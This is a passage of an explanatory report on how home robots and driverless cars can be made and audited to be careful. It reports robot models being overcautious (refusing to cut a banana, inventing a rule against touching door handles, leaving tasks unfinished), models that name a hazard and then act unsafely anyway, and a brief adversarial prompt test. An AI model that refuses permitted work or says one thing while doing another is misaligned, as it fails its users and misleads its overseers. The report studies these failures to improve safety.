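The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a broader standard by requiring the government to write safety principles under which driverless vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This resembles the existing test for careless driving, which is whether someone drives below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. That test covers all of a person's driving, including the speed they choose before anything goes wrong. The Highway Code advises drivers to go slowly past parked vehicles because children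 may run out. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such benchmarks, likewise ties the word "careful" to perceiving a risk in time.

The British standard's weakness is that it gives no number, so two experts could reasonably disagree about whether a careful driver would have passed that queue at 17 mph. Most human drivers don't slow to a crawl at every parked van, so a regulator would have to decide whether "careful" describes what good drivers do or what they ought to do. The same difficulty arises when a robot learns from people who leave mugs at the edge of the counter.

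Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gives a number, but it is mainly a method for deciding who is to blame. As Graubohm and colleagues explain, a car is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden area if it stops accelerating as soon as the pedestrian becomes visible and its average speed from then until the collision is lower than the pedestrian's.

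The condition on average speed is strict. If Waymo's car braked evenly from 17 to 6 mph, it averaged 11.5 mph, or 5.1 m/s, and any delay before braking would raise that average. A nine-year-old who has just got out of a car is unlikely to move that fast on average, so the car would probably count as responsible for the collision. Graubohm and colleagues estimate that meeting the condition may require driving below 10 km/h near hidden areas, before anyone has appeared. They also find the RSS documents contradictory, because Mobileye elsewhere calls it "too defensive" to slow down for a person who might emerge from any hidden spot. Mobileye bases this on a pedestrian who runs as fast as a human can, which would keep a car below 1 m/s even 5 metres from the parked vehicles.

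| Benchmark | What it requires near a school | The Santa Monica car |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's model driver | Respond at least as well as an attentive driver once a child appears | Passes, on Waymo's figures |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver, which includes slowing in advance | Open to argument |
| RSS | Stop accelerating, and average less than the child's speed until impact | Probably fails |

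Of the three, the British standard comes closest to what NHTSA is asking. To turn that standard into a speed, a developer would still need something like the hidden-child calculation and would have to defend its assumptions.

### What carries over to a kitchen

The calculation works for any machine that passes a blind corner. Suppose the tea robot passes half a metre from the corner of the island, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and brakes gently enough to keep the tea in the mug, taking 0.99 seconds to stop from 1 m/s. If a toddler may walk out at 1.6 m/s, the robot must pass the corner at no more than 0.43 m/s. If the toddler may run at 10 km/h, the limit falls to 0.16 m/s. If the robot passes a metre from the corner instead, it can go at 0.53 m/s even with a running toddler. A designer should therefore route the robot farther from the corner before reducing its speed, where the kitchen is wide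 enough. The certified separation distance still applies and may require the robot to go slower. A robot that stops in time may also still be holding hot tea within the toddler's reach.

German law distinguishes between adults and children in the way a home robot needs to. Graubohm and colleagues explain that a driver may trust adults on the pavement not to run into the road, unless they show clear signs of impaired judgement, but may not trust children in the same way.

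Drivers can also learn a lot from the road about where to be careful. The signs in Santa Monica marked a school zone, and a map could hold its boundaries and hours. But the limit rose from 15 to 25 mph about 40 feet before where the girl crossed, and children are no less likely to run out just past the sign. Kitchens have no signs. The nearest equivalent is for the household to tell the robot that a toddler lives there, and the robot should use that information everywhere in the home, including rooms where it has never seen the child.

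Driverless cars and home robots differ even more in record-keeping. Waymo has to report crashes to NHTSA, and investigators had video from two sources. Outsiders can also count violations of a clear rule, even when nobody is hurt. Claims Journal reports that Austin's school district documented 19 times Waymo cars broke the law around school buses, and that schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software fix in December 2025. But NHTSA found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, and in November 2026 it opened a new query into 2,895 vehicles. Nobody outside the house is watching a home robot, so a failed fix could go unnoticed for much longer.

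Near misses are hard to judge even in public. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports a dispute over a car that stopped within 13 feet of a two-year-old who had fallen in a San Francisco crosswalk. The father says it nearly ran her over, and Waymo says it would not have hit her. The distance alone is not enough to settle the dispute, because a car may stop there after slowing in good time or after braking at the last moment. Its speed over the preceding seconds would be much better evidence. A home robot should therefore record its speed, its clearance and what it had detected whenever it passes close to a child, even if nothing goes wrong.

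Drivers also have an established legal standard of care, while a court would have few precedents for how fast a robot should carry tea past a kitchen island. Until more cases are decided, a manufacturer can write down how fast it assumes a hidden toddler moves, how quickly its robot reacts and how much room the robot leaves, so that a regulator or a parent can dispute the numbers before anyone gets hurt.

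## Train a robot model to be careful by itself

A VLA has no separate limits for an engineer to check, so any care it takes on its own has to come from its training. Most of that training consists of demonstrations in which people steer a robot through a task without mishap.

### Why successful demonstrations leave out danger

Suppose a VLA learns to carry tea from 1,000 demonstrations in which nobody spills any. Imitation training typically penalises the difference between the model's movement and the demonstrator's, so passing a laptop 5 centimetres closer than the demonstrator did is penalised as much as passing it 5 centimetres farther away. No laptop gets wet in the data, so the model can't learn from it which error is dangerous. If the model drifts towards the laptop in a real kitchen, it also reaches a position that no demonstrator was in, so it has no example of how to recover.

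*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) shows that a robot model can succeed at a task in most runs but rarely do it safely. The team tested GR00T, a VLA from Nvidia, in simulated homes that record damage, without training it further on their tasks. It opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, but did so without damaging anything in only 4% of runs. It turned on a stove in 88% of runs, but did so safely in only 8%. Both skills would look nearly solved on a benchmark that counts only finished tasks.

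More demonstrations of the same kind would not help much, and dangerous ones are hard to get. Sinha and colleagues point out that collecting them may itself put people and robots in harm's way. Learning by trial and error has the same problem. As the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes, unsafe exploration by a robot has physical consequences that a language model's bad sentence does not. Developers therefore need other evidence of what danger looks like:

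| Data | What a model could learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses on real robots | How this robot moves just before something goes wrong | Most rare accidents |
| Simulated damage | How force, heat and liquid harm objects | Anything the simulator does not model, such as a scald |
| Injury reports | What hurts people, and how badly | The robot's movements |
| Generated images and videos | What a hazard looks like before it does harm | Hazards that the generating model never produces |

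A home robot that logs every close pass near a child would also collect near misses for training. Generated scenes are much cheaper, but Sinha and colleagues warn that generative models are poor at predicting situations missing from their training data, so the scenes may leave out the rarest hazards.

### Rules written from imagined accidents

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) introduces ASIMOV, a large set of questions about what a robot or person should do, built from injury reports and generated images. The image questions start from ordinary video frames of homes and offices. A VLM proposes a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edits the frame. The VLM then invents several contexts for the new image and writes good and bad instructions for each.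 For example, picking up a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a butler clearing a table.

The injury questions come from a US system that collects reports from about 100 hospital emergency departments. Sermanet and colleagues used a model to rewrite 338,265 cases from 2023 as situations told by the person at risk. In one, a 68-year-old woman is about to fetch a chair to reach a high shelf, and the model answering the question has to judge an instruction to stand on the very edge of the chair.

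While writing the image questions, the VLM wrote rules to prevent the bad outcomes. The injury reports supplied questions but no rules. Software then combined the rules into a "constitution", a list in ordinary language, leaving out any rule that repeated or contradicted another. In some versions, a language model also looked for situations where a rule gave the wrong answer and amended the rule, up to ten times.

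A developer uses a constitution by putting it before the question that the model has to answer. The model then judges whether an instruction breaks any rule, and the robot can refuse an instruction that does. This steers the model more than it trains it, because the weights stay the same. One advantage is that a hospital or a parent can read and change the rules.

The best constitution reached an alignment rate of 84.3%. This is the share of the model's yes-or-no judgements that matched people's, averaged over an ordinary mode and a hostile mode in which the prompt told the model to swap good and bad:

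| Rules | Ordinary mode | Hostile mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The generated rules improved agreement by only about 4 percentage points in ordinary mode. Most of the rise in the average comes from hostile mode, where the model without rules had to answer a different question that left it more exposed to the attack. The result is therefore good evidence that explicit rules help a model resist a bad prompt, but weaker evidence that they make a well-behaved model more careful.

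The rate also doesn't measure how carefully a robot moves, because the model judged written instructions and no robot carried them out. One generated rule is to move slowly and predictably near people, but it doesn't specify how slowly to carry a mug of tea. And a single accuracy figure doesn't separate missed dangers from needless refusals, which have very different consequences in a kitchen.

The rules also helped with hazards they were not written for. On the injury questions, a short constitution generated from images raised agreement from 89.7% to 94.7%, a difference of only about eight answers because that test set has 163 human labels. Long constitutions are slow to process. The best one has about 298,000 characters. Another has 12,545 characters and scored 82.3%, and it is probably the better choice for a robot that has to answer quickly.

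### Seeing danger in time to act

A robot has to recognise a hazard while it can still do something about it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests this with ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the benchmark. One model wrote a scenario and a possible action from a hospital report, a second model criticised them, and the first revised them. This produced 319 text scenarios. A video generator made 287 clips of 5 to 10 seconds in which a safe situation turns dangerous. Five people labelled each clip and marked the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Jindal and colleagues kept only clips for which these times roughly agreed.

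A third part of the test has 164 images, each paired with a limit on the robot's body. For example, a robot may be able to lift 10 kg with each arm and nothing above 20 kg, and the model has to point to the objects it can safely pick up. The scores are from September 2025:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury from text | 92.3% on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
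| Judge from text whether the risk is severe | 88.7% on average for the same models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | 74% for the top models |
| Judge how severe the risk is after the action | 66% for the top models |
| Time the last chance to step in | Off by 0.75 seconds on average for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Respect the limits of the robot's body | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

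Newer models would probably score higher, so the differences between tasks are more informative than the scores. The models did well at identifying what injures people but were worse at predicting what an action would do, which is the ability a robot needs most. Their accuracy in recognising risks was also lower on video than on text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

The timing error is large for a moving robot. A kitchen robot that can react and brake in 0.4 seconds still stops too late if its estimate of the last safe moment is 0.75 seconds late. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos.

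Jindal and colleagues then trained a model to reason about its own body. They made 200 new pairs of an image and a limit, each with a worked answer that goes through the same steps:

1. Restate the limit.
2. List every object in the image and mark whether it respects the limit.
3. Point only to the objects that do.

They fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemini Robotics model on these answers. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from rewards, to penalise any point that landed on a forbidden object. The trained model broke the limits less often than every other model tested, and its reasoning was half as long. In one example, the robot had to avoid touching anything hot from friction. The original model pointed to a smoking rope, while the trained one marked the rope as forbidden and pointed to metal fittings nearby.

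This approach is attractive because it uses only two hundred examples. The limits are sentences in the prompt, so a manufacturer that changes the gripper could also edit the sentence instead of retraining the model. But the training pairs were made the same way as the test, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with this kind of puzzle. Pointing at a mug is also much easier than carrying it level.

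### Giving movement a damage score

Knowing that tea ruins laptops doesn't teach a VLA how gently to turn its wrist. For that, training needs a harm signal that changes with the movement. Balaji and colleagues' simulator gives every object, and the robot itself, a health score that starts at 100. For liquid, the loss at each time step is

damage = rate × max(liquid touching the object − tolerated amount, 0)

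Suppose a laptop tolerates 5 simulated droplets and loses 2 points for each one above that. It loses 20 points at 15 droplets and is destroyed at 55. A waterproof mug has a very high tolerance and loses nothing. The same scoring applies to heat, using a temperature range, and to force, using a load that combines sudden impacts and steady squeezing. A model can learn from these scores that a small spill is better than a big one, which it couldn't learn from a simple "unsafe" label.

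Developers can show the score to the people giving demonstrations, who then notice damage outside the camera's view. They can also delete any demonstration in which an object's health falls below 95, or subtract the damage, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the reward in reinforcement learning. In a task that involved moving a cup of water, subtracting the damage from the reward raised the rate of safe completion from 20% to 100%.

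Deleting damaging demonstrations also worked on a real robot arm. Balaji and colleagues compared a policy trained on the filtered demonstrations with one trained on demonstrations people gave without seeing the health scores. In 20 trials per policy, the robot shelved a cereal box among fragile objects and poured water near a laptop. Unsafe behaviour fell from 75% of trials to 15%, while task completion stayed about the same (70% and 75%). The robot received the objects' positions directly, so the experiment did not test whether it could recognise a laptop.

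A model that imitates only the undamaged runs copies careful people but has no examples of damage to learn from. Reinforcement learning keeps the bad outcomes and penalises them, so it should teach the model more about where damage begins. Both methods depend on someone setting tolerances by hand for each object, and the simulator has no equivalent score for damage to a child's skin.

### Training under a limit on harm

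Subtracting damage from the reward lets a robot make up for harm by working faster. Constrained reinforcement learning instead puts a ceiling on harm:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] while E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at time t, cₜ is the safety cost, and E is the average over many runs. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards and costs count a little less. The robot should do the task as well as it can while its expected cost stays at or below d.

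*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to VLAs in simulated homes. A robot gets a penalty of 1 when, for example, it repeatedly hits the walls of a corner, knocks over fragile things beside its target or touches a lit stove. The software trains the model to maximize the reward minus λ times the penalty. It raises λ while the average penalty is above the limit and lowers λ when it is below, so the designer doesn't have to pick λ in advance.

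When the robot had to find an object, its average safety cost per run was 12.4 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 1.9 after training with the constraint. Success rose slightly, from 82% to 87%, so the robot did not become safer by standing still. The training scenes also mattered, because a model can't learn to avoid fragile objects if it never has a chance to break one. With the same algorithm but single rooms without deliberate hazards, the cost was 5.0 and success fell to 65%.

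The limit d is again a caution threshold that somebody chose. Zhang and colleagues set it at 20% of the violations that ordinary training produced, or about 2.3 per run, and also tried 10% and 50%. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it doesn't establish how much harm a household should accept.

In the kitchen, choosing d also sets how much delay counts as equal to one scald. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of a toddler, crossing fast saves 5 seconds but raises the chance of a scald from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 100,000. If d allows one scald in 200,000 errands, the quickest policy within that limit goes fast on about 47% of errands and slowly on the others, even though the robot has the same evidence each time. It uses the whole allowance because being safer than the limit earns no reward. The matching value of λ is about 526,000 seconds, so the designer has treated one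 scald as equal to about six days of delay, perhaps without noticing. The robot would go slowly every time only if the limit were 1 in 2 million.

The formula allows a separate limit for each kind of harm, and injuries to children need a limit that no other harm counts toward. But each limit applies to an average during training. *VLSA* (2025) argues that with reinforcement learning alone, nothing enforces the limits while the robot is running, so the trained model still needs a safety filter.

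### Learning to foresee a spill

A useful model would recognise the moment after which a spill is unavoidable, because by the time a camera sees tea on the laptop, it is too late to brake. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter that learns to do this from images. It is called a latent safety filter because it works on a latent state, z, which is a compressed description of the scene.

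The filter needs a world model, which predicts how z will change after each possible movement, and a classifier ℓ(z), which is positive for safe scenes and negative once something has spilled. It then calculates

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), the highest expected V(next z) over all movements }

V is roughly the lowest value ℓ will reach if the robot does its best from now on. Suppose the mug is upright, with ℓ = 1, but the robot is moving so fast that every possible movement leads to a spill with V = −1. Then V is already −1, although no tea has spilled yet. If braking gently would instead lead to a state with V = 0.5, then V is 0.5 and the robot can still avoid a spill. While V is positive, the filter lets the robot follow its usual policy. When V falls to zero, the filter takes over and chooses the movements that keep V highest.

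Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on an arm lifting an open bag of sweets, which spills if the arm yanks it up from the bottom. People could steer the arm freely, and the filter corrected movements that would have caused a spill. In simulation, it reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an imitation-trained policy without the filter. Such a filter could learn how the tea robot's full mug behaves when the robot brakes, without an engineer's pendulum model.

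The data has to include failures, or at least enough variety to predict them. A laboratory can easily stage spills with cold water and a broken laptop, but it is much harder to collect data on a child grabbing at the mug. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution would give assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and classifier. A filter trained without examples of a child reaching up would have no good basis for predicting the spill.

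The same calculation can also guide training. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses a VLM to grade each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has. From these grades, a second model learns to predict whether the robot can still stay safe. The VLA learns only from the task reward if the robot can, and only how to get back to safety if it can't. Across five simulated settings, this cut safety costs by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised success by 13 percentage points. When a robot arm had to reach past an obstacle, success without any violation rose from 34% to 45%, which is still far too low for a home. Tayal and Nambi chose the weights on the VLM's questions by hand, and a cost budget still controls how hard training pushes the robot back to safety.

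*SafeDojo* (2026) trains VLAs on safety costs that a video world model predicts, so a robot can learn from predicted accidents without breaking real objects. However, the video model's accuracy limits how careful the robot can become.

### How training goes wrong

A robot that never moves has a safety cost of zero, so it stays within any limit d. Similarly, a model that points to nothing has a violation rate of zero on ASIMOV-2.0. Jindal and colleagues guarded against this by checking that their trained model still pointed accurately. In a kitchen, a robot with this failure would leave the mug on the counter or halt at every chair.

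Coarse harm signals seem to make robots too cautious. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the graded scores with a plain signal for collision or no collision, a wheeled robot's cost fell from 6.9 to 2.8, but its success rate also fell from 54% to 31%. A robot arm's success rate fell from 45% to 25%, though success barely changed in a third setting and rose in a fourth. Written rules can also be too cautious. In a live test, Sermanet and colleagues' system objected to cutting a banana because it classed the banana as fragile, and one generated rule forbade touching door handles without adult supervision.

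A model can also learn the wrong cue. For example, a model might train in 2,000 kitchens, half of them with a child, where toys lie on the floor in 950 of the kitchens with a child and 50 of those without. If it slowed down for toys and ignored children, it would be right 95% of the time, but it would pass the other 50 children at full speed and slow down needlessly in 50 kitchens with no child. Sinha and colleagues describe the general problem as doing the right thing for the wrong internal reasons, which makes failures hard to anticipate.

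The first ASIMOV dataset had a shortcut of this kind. Sermanet and colleagues found that a model could often judge an instruction without using the image, because an order to swing a chainsaw around is bad almost anywhere. They added questions that depend on the image, such as whether to put a finger under the object shown. A developer could also use their image-editing method to make two versions of one kitchen image, one with only a child added and one with only toys added, and check that the robot slows down more for the child.

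A trained robot can also become less careful when its surroundings change. Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting and materials in SafeVLA's simulated homes after training. In the object-finding task, every change raised the average cost above the training limit of 2.3, and all of them together raised it to 3.2. The robot still found the object more than 80% of the time, so someone who checked only its success rate would hardly have noticed. ShieldVLA did better in one of these tests, where its cost fell from 1.44 to 0.77 under new colours and lighting. Tayal and Nambi think its safety estimates become more pessimistic when images look unfamiliar, which is how a careful robot should respond. But on the wheeled robot, the same changes raised its cost from 6.9 to 10.7.

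A change to the robot's body may be harder to spot, because the robot can move exactly as before. Suppose a VLA has learned to pass people at 0.54 m/s with an arm whose effective mass is 15 kg, and the manufacturer then installs it on an arm whose effective mass is 30 kg. The contact formula now gives a force of about 350 N instead of 280 N for a blow to an adult's chest at that speed, and the permitted speed falls to 0.43 m/s. The camera images may look almost the same with either arm, so the model would probably not slow down. The manufacturer therefore has to recalculate the certified limits for the new arm and test the model on it again.

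## Audit whether the robot is careful in the right places

An auditor can find out whether a robot slows down for a toddler, for toys on the floor, or for no good reason by changing one thing in the room and measuring whether the robot's movement changes to match. Counting finished errands alone can't show this. The test requires only the robot's movements, so it works even for a VLA with no separate limits to inspect.

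### Change one thing at a time

The audit starts with a list of hazards, which can be drawn from injury records, the manufacturer's near misses and visits to real homes. For each hazard, the auditor notes the fact that makes the scene dangerous, such as a full mug or a child nearby, and how much that fact should change the robot's behaviour. The auditor should write these requirements before the first run, because almost any result can look reasonable afterwards. The list should also include changes that should not affect the robot's behaviour, such as the colour of the mug.

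The auditor then builds two scenes that differ only in that one fact. The toddler in one scene and the adult in the other should both be life-size dummies. If only one is, the robot may be reacting to the difference between a person and a dummy. The "empty" mug should hold a dry weight if the auditor wants to know whether the robot responds to liquid or just to a heavier load. Cold water can stand in for tea as long as the instruction calls it hot tea.

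The robot runs each scene about 20 times, in random order. Cameras outside the robot measure its speed and its closest distance to the hazard, and a sensor in the mug's handle measures its grip. The robot's own log is not enough, because a robot that has put the child in the wrong place on its map will also record the wrong distance.

The auditor checks whether the behaviour changed in the right direction and by enough, and how long the change took. The numbers in the table below are invented, for a robot that normally crosses the kitchen at 0.50 m/s. Clearance is the distance to the nearest figure, except in the third row, where it is the distance to the laptop or book.

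| Change between scenes | Requirement | Speed (m/s) | Clearance (m) | Grip (N) | Delay before slowing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult figure → toddler figure, in view | At most 0.25 m/s | 0.50 → 0.22 | 1.2 → 1.6 | 9 → 9 | 0.2 s | Pass |
| Dry weight → water in the mug | At most 0.35 m/s | 0.50 → 0.47 | 1.2 → 1.2 | 9 → 11 | None | Too small |
| Book → laptop on the counter | At least 0.30 m away | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.05 → 0.35 | 9 → 9 | None | Pass |
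| Adult figure only → toddler figure also slides out from behind the island | Slows within 0.3 s | 0.50 → 0.10 | 1.2 → 0.4 | 9 → 9 | 0.9 s | Too late |
| White mug → blue mug | No change | 0.50 → 0.36 | 1.2 → 1.2 | 9 → 9 | None | Needless |

With water in the mug, the robot slows by only 0.03 m/s. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.06 m/s across pairs of runs, averaging 20 pairs estimates it to within about 0.03 m/s. The robot probably slows down for the water, but by far less than the required 0.15 m/s. When the toddler figure slides out, the robot eventually slows to a safe speed, but first travels 45 centimetres at full speed. A real toddler walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 1.4 metres in that time.

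Testing direction takes few pairs. If the change made no difference, five pairs would all go the right way in only one of 32 audits. But the average can meet the requirement even when one run is dangerous. For example, a robot that passes the toddler at 0.20 m/s 19 times and at 0.50 m/s once averages 0.215 m/s, which is within the limit. The auditor should therefore also count the runs that break the requirement.

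### Too bold or too timid

A robot can be too bold, taking risks that a careful person would avoid, or too timid. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured both in general-purpose models that control a robot arm directly. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. A run counts as harmful if the robot causes harm or comes close, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand. Each model ran every simulated task three times and every physical task once.

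| Model | Harmful, simulated | Safe success, simulated | Harmful, physical | Safe success, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 75.0% | 2 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 79.0% | 2 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 72.1% | 5 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 23.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
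| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 3 of 13 |

The models did poorly on harmless requests where the obvious route was dangerous. One example, similar to the tea errand, was putting a cup on a coaster when a laptop was between them. On the physical arm, GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk directly over a power strip.

Harm rates alone would favour a robot that does very little. The Dream API, a commercial service for controlling robots, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but succeeded safely in only 11. It would not put down a plate in a safe place after the user had mentioned a peanut allergy. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the harm from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 to unsteady movement rather than poor judgement. An auditor should record the two separately, because getting better at reading a scene would not make a robot's arm steadier.

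Telling a model to be careful can make it leave more tasks unfinished. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested five older models on simulated tasks, with 100 runs of each. Three of the models were also given prompts that stressed avoiding risk on four hazardous tasks, and all three ended in a safe state more often. But GPT-4o's rate of finishing the task safely fell from 59% to 21%, because many more of its runs ended safely with the task unfinished. The rate for a smaller model, Qwen 7B, rose from 19% to 47% with such prompts. A manufacturer can't assume that a safety prompt that helped one model will help another.

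### Right for the wrong reason

To catch a robot that has learned to slow down for toys instead of children, the auditor needs four scenes, with and without the toddler figure and with and without toys. These speeds are also invented:

| | No toys | Toys on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| No toddler | 0.50 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| Toddler | 0.46 m/s | 0.22 m/s |

The toys slow this robot by about 0.25 m/s, and the toddler slows it by about 0.03 m/s. An auditor who tested only a bare kitchen and one with both toys and a toddler would have seen the robot slow from 0.50 to 0.22 m/s and passed it. It is sensible for the robot to slow down some for toys, because they are reasonable evidence that a child lives in the house, but it should slow at least as much for the child.

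A robot can also seem careful when it is only skilled. Zhang and colleagues had models plan how a robot should water a plant, with and without a power strip nearby that the robot had to move first. With an easy grasp and no power strip, all five models succeeded safely every time. With the power strip, their rates of safe success ranged from 0% to 73%. With the power strip and a difficult grasp, GPT-4o mini finished watering in 64% of runs and did so safely in 36%. With the easier grasp, it finished every time but never safely. A better gripper could therefore make a careless robot more dangerous.

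### When the stated reason does not match the motion

Many of these models output an explanation along with their plan. The explanation is easy to read, but ResponsibleRobotBench gives a strong reason not to audit it. In one task, the robot had to cut fruit close to a person's hand and could ask for help first. GPT-4o mini correctly identified the hazard to the person in all 100 runs, but it never asked for help, it cut the fruit every time, and every run ended unsafe. Qwen 72B had the same record. GPT-4o also identified the hazard every time, but it asked for help in 88 runs and finished safely in 80.

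A model can also name a hazard that isn't there and still act correctly. In a scene with nothing flammable near a candle, GPT-4o's first output named a fire hazard in 88 of 100 runs, yet it lit the candle safely every time. An auditor who scored its words would have marked it down for over-caution that never affected the robot's actions.

Sometimes the plan includes the right precaution, but the robot can't carry it out. In 52 of 100 watering runs with one set of prompts, GPT-4o mini planned to move the power strip but left out the step of picking it up. All 52 runs ended unsafely, and in 32 of them the robot watered the plant anyway. The auditor should score the robot's movements and use its explanation only to work out what went wrong.

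Zhang and colleagues judged safety from the state at the end of each run. That works for a power strip, which stays where the robot leaves it. This check would miss a robot that carried tea over a laptop and set the tea down safely on the other side, so a kitchen audit has to measure the whole path.

The list of actions the robot may choose from also matters. GPT-4o mini never asked for help in the fruit task, but its safe success rate on hazards to people was 44% when asking for help was on the list and zero when it wasn't. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this fully. An auditor should test the exact software the manufacturer will sell, because even an option the robot never uses may affect the result.

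### Does the robot notice people, and children in particular?

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026. It is a VLM that plans a robot's task and hands the movements to a VLA. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe two safety tests, one on detecting nearby people and one on keeping to physical constraints given as instructions. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post from a company that sells customer-service AI, lists the scores that Google DeepMind published:

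| Model | Human proximity, 1 m | Safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 93.0% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 95.9% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 51.1% | 47.2% |

ER 2 did much better than ER 1.6, which was only about four months old. ER 1.6 did worse than both general-purpose models on both tests, even though Google had built it for robots. A buyer should therefore ask for an audit of each version rather than rely on the maker's name.

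A score of 93.0% doesn't separate missed people from false alarms, and those errors have very different consequences. A person detected at one metre is also already too close to the kitchen robot, which had to stay 1.09 metres from the adult when moving at 1 m/s. According to Utomo, the streaming version of ER 2 accepts only one image per second, so at that speed the robot would travel a metre between images.

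Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when someone is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls such a stop a key requirement in collaborative safety standards. Those standards also require the function to be safety-rated, but Google DeepMind describes the same feature in an earlier model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the model card for ER 2, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including anywhere a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. A kitchen with hot tea, a laptop and a toddler seems to fit that description.

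Google DeepMind also introduced a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planner like ER 2 can supervise a VLA safely. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. These are the right abilities to test for the tea errand, since the planner may have to stop a VLA from taking the mug over the laptop. The launch posts give no scores, but Utomo notes that the results are in a separate technical report. A refusal score would also be hard to interpret without matching safe requests for comparison.

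None of these scores shows whether a model misses children more often than adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images and found that the share of children missed was about 20% higher than the share of adults missed. Those detectors are older than the models above, and a child on a pavement is usually farther away than one in a kitchen, so the gap may be a different size indoors. A toddler indoors may also be crawling, or standing so close to the counter that the robot's camera points over their head.

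An auditor should therefore report misses for children and adults separately. The auditor needs about 430 scenes with children and 430 with adults to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 5% and a 10% miss rate.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a robot has a probability p of failing on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it gets through n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, which is approximately

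p = 3/n

After 60 clean runs, the robot could still have a failure rate of 5%. The auditor would need about 5,700 clean runs to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,900, the earlier threshold for slowing down. At five minutes each, that is 475 hours, or about 20 days without a break. If the robot fails once, the auditor can still show that it meets the target, but the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so this would take roughly 9,000 runs in total.

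RoboRisk shows why a few harmless runs are weak evidence that a robot is safe. Zhu and colleagues added a software layer that reviews each task and action before the robot carries it out. With it, four of the five models tested on the physical arm caused no harm in 13 runs each, but each could still plausibly have a harm rate of up to about 21%. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 2 of 13 runs without the layer and in none with it. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if the layer had no effect. The simulated results are much stronger evidence, because GPT-6 Astra's harmful runs fell from 31 of 276 to none.

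Even those 276 runs are not 276 independent tests, because they consist of 92 tasks with three runs each. Runs in the same kitchen, with the same figure and the same light, tend to succeed or fail together. A common correction in survey statistics is

effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of runs per kitchen and r measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. Suppose an auditor does 57 runs in each of 100 kitchens, and r is 0.1. The 5,700 runs are then worth only about 860 independent ones, and a clean record rules out a failure rate above about 1 in 290. It is better to do a few runs in each of many kitchens than many runs in a few.

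The count also restarts when the manufacturer changes the model, unless it can show that the change doesn't affect the behaviour under test. Without this rule, a manufacturer could fix each failure as it appeared, discard the earlier runs, and eventually report a clean series.

### What simulation can and cannot add

A simulator can run scenes too dangerous to stage with a real child, such as a toddler running into the robot's arm. It can also create closely matched pairs of scenes by replacing an adult with a child and changing almost nothing else. A failure in simulation is good reason to repeat the scene with the real robot and a dummy.

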